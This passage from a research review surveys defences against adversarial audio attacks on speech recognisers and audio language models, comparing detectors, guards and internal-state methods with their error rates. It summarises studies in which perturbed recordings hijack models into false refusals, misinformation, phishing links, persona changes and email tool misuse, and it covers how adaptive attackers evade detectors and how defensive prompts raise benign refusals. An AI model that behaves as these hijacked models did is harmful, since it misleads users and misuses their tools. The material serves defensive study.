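| Plain gradient | 6% | 11% |
| Integrated gradients | 21% | 25% |
| Grad-CAM | 51% | 73% |
| L-MAC | 86% | 83% |
| *Accuracy of the classifier itself* | *38.6%* | *79.3%* |

The type of noise affected Grad-CAM considerably but L-MAC very little. However, the measure compares the explanation with the classifier's answer, even when that answer is wrong. With white noise, more than 60% of the answers were wrong, so L-MAC mostly gave faithful explanations of mistakes. These may help a developer find out what went wrong but would not help an operator find an attack.

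Grad-CAM's scores also need some caution. When Paissan and colleagues replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, the Grad-CAM maps remained practically unchanged, so they are weak evidence of what the classifier had learned.

### How noise spreads the relevance

A map can become unreadable before the detector fails. To see why, suppose a simplified detector adds up contributions from 8,000 points in a spectrogram. Background noise contributes a fixed amount at each point, with a random plus or minus sign, and the perturbation adds 0.03 at every point, which raises the total by 8,000 × 0.03 = 240. The noise contributions largely cancel, so their total typically grows only with the square root of the number of points.

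| Noise contribution per point | Perturbation relative to noise at one point | Typical total from noise | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 30% | ±9 | Above 0.999 |
| ±1 | 3% | ±89 | 0.97 |
| ±3.2 | 0.9% | ±283 | 0.73 |
| ±10 | 0.3% | ±894 | 0.58 |

In the second row, the detector ranks 97% of pairs correctly, but a map of its contributions would look like random speckle because almost all of the relevance at any one point comes from noise. The detector works by adding up thousands of tiny effects, which a person looking at individual bright spots cannot do. More noise lowers the contrast of the map and also weakens the detector. A real detector is not a simple sum, and real noise is not independent at every point, so only the direction of the effect applies to real detectors.

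Averaging maps over many recordings can reveal a faint pattern. A developer might learn this way that a detector generally relies on frequencies above 6,000 Hz. But the average would not explain why the detector flagged a particular recording, which is usually what the operator wants to know.

When noise reduces a detector to guessing, as kitchen noise did at 0 dB, there are no real detections to explain. An attribution method would still produce a map for every alarm, including the false ones. If half of the recordings are attacks and the detector flags recordings at random, about half of the maps will be for benign recordings. The bright regions in those maps show what affected the score, but they aren't evidence of tampering.

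### Changing the explanation but not the verdict

An attacker can also distort an explanation on purpose. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, June 2026) tested this on 100 recordings from a collection of real and AI-generated songs. It used three deepfake detectors and made maps with Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation.

Their attack searches for a small change to the sound that makes the map as different as possible from the original. It penalizes changes that a model of human hearing predicts would be audible, and changes that alter the detector's decision. The resulting maps were visibly distorted and more diffuse, but the decisions stayed the same. Median sound quality was between 3.8 and 4.4 on a scale with a maximum of 4.5, compared with about 2.8 for a simpler attack without the hearing model.

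The paper ranks the three detectors by how easily their maps changed, but it doesn't give the average similarity between old and new maps, so the size of the distortion is hard to judge. A transformer that processes the spectrogram in small patches was the most vulnerable. Dense sound with a lot of high-frequency energy, such as rock and electronic music, was easier to manipulate than sparse music with frequent silences. Kitłowski and colleagues suggest that dense sound can mask a larger change.

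Background noise also fills silences and can mask small changes, so it may help an attacker distort a map. But ordinary noise is not tuned to distort maps. It damaged Whisper's transcripts far less than tuned perturbations did, and it might also distort maps less. The study did not add random noise for comparison.

Distorting a recording can also make a model's written explanation less likely to support its verdict. In *SARA*, Nguyen, Fleming and Le (2026) trained five audio language models to give reasons before deciding whether speech was fake. They then altered the recordings with background noise, changes in timing and pitch, and other acoustic distortions. The share of reasons that supported the model's own verdict fell by an average of 14.2 percentage points, with drops ranging from 7.8 to 27.4 points across the models. These averages combine all the distortions, so they don't isolate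 the effect of noise or show how it changes with the signal-to-noise ratio.

A model can give reasons that fit its verdict but describe the sound incorrectly. In a separate test of how well the models perceived properties such as speaking speed, breathing and recording quality, the best one answered only 49% of the questions correctly.

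## Do these detectors protect audio language models?

In the few tests so far, detectors designed for speech recognisers gave audio language models little protection. Methods that use the model's internal states did better, but many operators don't have access to those states.

### Why free answers are harder to compare

WaveGuard alters a recording and checks whether its transcript changes, which works because clear speech has one correct transcript. An audio language model can give many correct answers to the same question. Asked what it hears, it might answer "A dog is barking" for the original recording and "It sounds like a barking dog" for the altered one. These answers have 16 and 28 characters, so turning one into the other takes at least 12 edits, and the character error rate is at least

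12 / 28 ≈ 0.43

This is above WaveGuard's threshold of 0.33 for Mel inversion with DeepSpeech, so the detector would flag a harmless recording. Audio language models also often choose their words partly at random, so the wording can change for the same audio.

Harmful answers vary just as much. Chen, Wang and colleagues used their reverberation-like perturbations to make 13 models misbehave in six ways. The models acted as if they could not hear the recording, refused ordinary requests, gave false information, passed on phishing links, took on a different persona or misused tools such as email. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%. An unnecessary refusal contains no harmful words, so checking the answer alone may reveal nothing wrong.

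The attacker in these tests controls only the recording and doesn't know what the user will ask about it, so the perturbation has to work with many different instructions. It doesn't have to fill the whole recording, though. Altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording hijacked the smallest model, Gemma-3n, in 58% of trials, and altering 30 seconds raised this to 89%. If a trained detector scored such a recording in 512-millisecond blocks and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign ones, it would raise about 23 false alarms, while only about 29 blocks would contain the 15-second perturbation.

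Even counting successful attacks takes judgement. When Chen, Kim and colleagues attacked Qwen2-Audio, a language model judged the answers and counted 76.7% of the attacks as successful. One of the researchers then labelled 120 of the answers by hand. The judge had counted 9.5% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 13.1% of the successful ones. If s is the true success rate, then

0.869s + 0.095(1 − s) = 0.767

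which gives an s of about 0.87. Allowing for the small sample, the researchers put the true rate between roughly 83% and 95%. Success rates from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare.

### WaveGuard and token masking

In April 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues tested several defences against their own attack. Since they could not compare transcripts, they adapted WaveGuard to compare the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). If p and q are a token's probabilities before and after the sound is altered, the difference is

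D = Σ (p − q) ln(p / q)

summed over all tokens. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and their probabilities change from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, D is 0.54. A change from 99% and 1% to 98% and 2% gives only 0.007.

The AUC was below 0.6 for all four transformations that Chen, Wang and colleagues tried: quantisation, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding. They suggest that the transformations don't remove reverberation-like perturbations well and that the probabilities are too unstable to serve as a signal. The original WaveGuard had an AUC of at least 0.99 against the Carlini and Wagner attack on DeepSpeech. Both the perturbation and the measure differed from those in the original tests, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered more. The four transformations did not include Mel inversion, which withstood adaptive attackers best when the victim model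 was a speech recogniser.

Another detector used the same measure but hid some of the audio tokens, the units in which the model represents sound, instead of altering the waveform. Its AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 and its equal error rate from 21% to 36%, with better results when it hid a smaller share of the tokens. Even at the best setting, with the threshold chosen to make the two error rates equal, it would wrongly flag about one in five benign recordings and miss about one in five attacks.

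Defences that rely on the model itself also achieved little. In tests on Voxtral-Mini, the researchers added examples of attacks to the model's prompt as a warning. This lowered the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour. They also asked the model to check whether its answer fitted the user's instruction. This check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of benign recordings. It almost always missed attacks that made the model refuse a request or act as if it could not hear.

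### A classifier based on attention

The most accurate detector in the April tests used the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each part of its input as it generates an answer. To make the attack work with any instruction, Chen, Wang and colleagues had tuned the perturbation to pull attention towards the recording and away from the user's request. The detector measures this pull as

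D = W(recording) − W(request)

where each W is a list of attention weights from all the model's layers. A standard method condenses this long list into a few numbers, and a linear classifier separates benign from adversarial recordings.

The classifier had a precision of 0.98 (98% of the recordings it flagged were adversarial) and a recall of 0.93 (it caught 93% of attacks). The researchers then simulated an adaptive attacker by weakening the pull on attention. This lowered the attack success rate by no more than ten percentage points, but precision fell to 0.90 and recall to 0.69, so the classifier missed 31% of attacks instead of 7%. If half of the test recordings were adversarial, the false positive rate rose from about 2% to 8%.

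This adaptive attacker changed only one setting of the attack. An attacker who optimised the perturbation against the classifier itself might evade it more often, as happened with the partial-transcript check for speech recognisers.

The classifier also needs attention weights, which customers of a commercial service normally can't see, so the service provider would have to run it. Those customers are still exposed to the attack. Recordings that the researchers made with local models also hijacked commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI. When the agent closely matched the local model, success rates ranged from 52% to 98%, depending on the agent and the misbehaviour.

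### Compression and added noise

If compression or noise reliably disabled attacks on audio language models, operators would have less need to detect them. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested MP3 compression, AAC compression and added white noise against two classes of attack. In one, the user tries to get forbidden content from the model. In the other, an outsider tries to make the model give a fixed reply by playing a sound after someone else's request.

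On ten models without these defences, attacks by users succeeded at least 46% of the time and attacks by outsiders nearly 100% of the time. The defences weakened attacks by users, particularly when the researchers added noise, but more than 20% still succeeded. Attacks by outsiders succeeded more than 90% of the time with every defence.

Chen, Song and colleagues offer two explanations. A model that can give many different answers may still respond to a weakened perturbation, and safety training has largely neglected attacks by outsiders. Some of the outsiders' recordings worked even before the researchers added any perturbation, so removing one through compression would not stop them, and a detector that looks for perturbations would find none in the original recordings.

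*I am bad (2025)* reports that degrading the sound did not reliably reduce the effect of attacks on an audio language model. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* reports that the effect of common transformations varied substantially with the model and the transformation.

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) found that cleaning the sound can work very well against a simpler attack, which used a perturbation of limited size tuned to make Qwen2-Audio comply with harmful requests. Without a defence, 20.5% of the attacks failed, compared with 99.2% after a standard noise-reduction program processed the recordings. However, the researchers counted any answer with no sign of compliance as a failed attack, even if it was meaningless.

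They therefore measured the effect on harmless recordings separately, using word error rates for audiobooks and a usefulness score from 1 to 10 for answers to general questions about sound:

| Treatment | Word error rate, clear speech | Word error rate, harder speech | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 5.3% | 6.77 |
| Noise reduction | 3.4% | 6.8% | 6.28 |
| White noise, up to 2% of full amplitude | 7.3% | 21.3% | 5.96 |
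| White noise, up to 10% of full amplitude | 27.9% | 58.1% | 5.25 |

Noise reduction also made the answers less useful, but by much less than added noise did. A comparison detector could use the cleaned audio only for checking and let the model answer the original, but Djanibekov and colleagues did not test this.

### Guards that judge content

Many safety systems for audio language models are guards, which decide whether a recording or an answer breaks a policy. Guards and tampering detectors can each miss what the other catches:

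| Recording | What a content guard can find | What a tampering detector can find |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in an ordinary voice | The request | Nothing |
| Harmful request with a perturbation | The request | The perturbation |
| Harmless speech with a perturbation | Nothing in the words | The perturbation |
| Harmless speech with background noise | Nothing, but may raise a false alarm | Nothing, but may raise a false alarm |

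*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a guard with two parts that work in parallel. SoundGuard classifies the waveform, checking for gunfire, screams, a child's voice or a public figure's voice, but not for perturbations. ContentGuard transcribes the speech with Whisper and classifies the text with a small language model. Rules then combine the two sets of scores, which lets the guard catch combinations that neither part would block on its own. For example, an operator might block a recording only if the "public figure" and "misinformation" scores both exceed their thresholds.

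AudioGuard was right 87.1% of the time on average across seven test sets, compared with 74.0% for Google's Gemini 3 and 67.2% for OpenAI's GPT-Audio. Where both sound and content risks applied, an answer counted as right only if the guard judged both correctly. AudioGuard's lead was largest on the researchers' own speech test, where it scored 83.2% against 35.7% for Gemini 3. That test uses the same risk categories as AudioGuard's training.

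One of the seven sets contained adversarial audio made with AdvWave. AudioGuard reached 95.3% on it and GPT-Audio reached 91.8%. AdvWave starts from a spoken harmful request, so AudioGuard may have recognised the words and ignored the perturbation. The result therefore doesn't show that AudioGuard can detect perturbations. Kang and colleagues did not test harmless sentences perturbed to make an audio language model give a harmful answer.

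A guard that also checks the model's answer might catch some of those attacks. Chen, Song and colleagues tested Llama-Guard-3, a text classifier from Meta that classifies a request and its response together. When the attacker was the user, it caught at least 94% of successful attacks but also flagged 50% to 100% of unsuccessful ones. In some of those unsuccessful attacks, the model had only repeated the request. When the attacker was an outsider, the guard caught none, probably because the fixed reply contained nothing sensitive except one swear word.

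### Safety and unnecessary refusals

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues compared the guard VoiceShield with a defensive prompt. They tested ten open models on 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, all in synthetic speech. For the last two attacks in the table, they created up to 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if any version worked. The versions differed either in speaking style, such as accent and emotion, or in signal processing, such as tempo, pitch, noise, echo and compression.

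| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Spoken jailbreak instructions | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request framed as a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request hidden among harmless content | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 speaking styles | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 signal transformations | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
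| *Average attack success rate* | *24.5%* | *16.5%* | *6.4%* |
| *Benign requests refused* | *17.1%* | *30.7%* | *46.1%* |

The averages include requests that use no attack technique. Without these requests, the averages are 28.0% with no defence, 19.0% with VoiceShield and 7.7% with the prompt.

VoiceShield almost eliminated openly worded jailbreaks but made little difference when the attacker varied the sound. It also led to many more refusals of benign requests. If a service received 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, VoiceShield at its average rates would prevent about eight successful attacks and cause about 1,350 more benign requests to be refused. The defensive prompt would prevent about 18 attacks and cause about 2,870 more refusals.

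Repeated attempts are also a problem for tampering detectors. If a detector misses 10% of altered recordings, and its errors are independent, an attacker who submits 20 versions has a chance of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

that at least one passes. Versions of the same recording are likely to have similar scores, so the real chance may be lower. An operator could also limit the number of attempts or block a user after several alarms.

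The signal transformations in this comparison are ordinary sound processing that nobody tuned against a model. A tampering detector that flagged them would also flag many harmless recordings with echo or compression. Feng and colleagues did not test perturbations tuned against a model, and the April tests suggest that a prompt would help less against them.

### Changing the model's internal states

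SPIRIT, the defence developed by Djanibekov and colleagues, tries to undo a perturbation's effect inside the model. It first measures how much each neuron's activity changes between clean and altered sound:

ΔA = average of |activity with altered sound − activity with clean sound|

It then selects the neurons that changed most, such as the top 5%, and replaces their activity with the values for clean sound. The rest of the model works as usual.

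This raised the share of failed attacks to as much as 99%, but the researchers used the original recordings as the clean sound. An operator doesn't have those and would have to estimate them with noise reduction. Djanibekov and colleagues did use noise reduction to measure the effect on harmless recordings. When they replaced 5% of the neurons in the language model, the usefulness score was 6.80, practically the same as without a defence, and the word error rate for clear speech rose from 2.6% to 3.2%. The 99% and the 6.80 therefore come from different versions of the method, and no version is shown to achieve both.

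SPIRIT needs full access to the model's internal activity and about three times the usual computation, not counting noise reduction. It treats every recording the same way, so it raises no alarms for an operator to investigate.

AEGIS, by contrast, decides for each recording whether to intervene. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, found that the middle layers of six audio language models still contained information that distinguished harmful from benign requests, even when the model went on to comply. AEGIS uses this information to calculate a risk score g between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, small trained additions to the later layers push the model towards a refusal:

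new state = old state + α · g · (learned adjustment)

The system raises α step by step until the model meets a set criterion for refusing.

Across 18 combinations of model and test set, AEGIS reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% when it was trained on all three types of attack data. It also increased refusals of benign requests by an average of 6.3 percentage points. When the researchers left the test set's type of attack out of the training data, the average share of unsafe answers was 2.6%. Those results varied between models, and Voxtral Small still gave unsafe answers to 10.3% and 13.2% of requests in two of the three test sets.

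Liao and colleagues also compared AEGIS with other defences on Qwen2-Audio. The first three columns give the share of unsafe answers in each test set:

| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Rise in benign refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | – |
| ALMGuard | 13.1% | 22.7% | 43.6% | 12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | 41.6 |
| Transcription with Whisper | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | 1.4 |
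| Defensive prompt | 9.7% | 27.0% | 33.9% | 12.0 |
| AEGIS, test set left out of training | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 5.3 |

ALMGuard is the closest of these to a signal-based defence. It adds a protective perturbation to selected bands of the Mel spectrogram to trigger the model's own safety behaviour. It did not reduce unsafe answers in any of the three test sets, although many of the attacks in those sets rely on wording or several speakers rather than perturbations. Chen, Kim and colleagues compared ALMGuard's choice of Mel bands with random choices in a small pilot, but the results were inconclusive.

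The risk score in AEGIS limits refusals of benign requests. When Liao and colleagues removed it and applied the adjustments to every recording, protection was similar, but these refusals rose by 21.9 points, compared with 5.3 with the score. An accurate detector can therefore make a strong intervention tolerable for ordinary users.

The absolute rates in these results are uncertain because Llama-Guard-3 decided which answers were unsafe, and Chen, Song and colleagues found that it makes many errors on answers to audio attacks. The comparison between defences is probably more reliable, since the same model judged all of them. The risk score measures harmful intent rather than tampering, so it may miss a perturbation that makes a model ignore a harmless recording. Liao and colleagues did not test this kind of attack or an adaptive attacker.

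### Evidence that comes only from other models

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) surveyed voice agents in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* and concluded that most audio-level defences, including the original WaveGuard and the diffusion method AudioPure, have been tested on speech recognition, speaker verification or speech privacy. They consider the effect of such defences on audio language models less established.

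The published evidence for Mel inversion, noise flooding, partial transcripts, DistriBlock and precision-varying prediction comes from speech recognisers and classifiers of spoken commands. All except DistriBlock compare transcripts or predicted words, so they would need a different measure for free-form answers. An operator could ask the audio language model for a transcript and compare that, but a perturbation tuned to change the model's responses to other instructions might leave the transcript unchanged. The detectors that rebuild sound with a vocoder, a codec or MDD compare similarity scores from speaker verification, which audio language models don't produce.

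Rebuilding the sound may also remove information that an audio language model needs. Kayhan and Yan note that purification for speech recognition is designed to keep speech intelligible, while deepfake detection depends on subtler cues. The same concern applies to models that answer questions about emotion, music or background sounds. If rebuilding keeps the words but alters the tone of voice, it could change a correct answer and cause a false alarm.

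Trained detectors are easier to transfer to audio language models because they don't use the victim model's output. But Nielsen and Tan's evidence for inverse filter banks and their measurements at five levels of background noise come from attacks on DeepSpeech and a command classifier. Attacks on audio language models can be louder, spread differently across the spectrum or resemble echo, so the detectors' AUCs on these attacks may be higher or lower than in those experiments.
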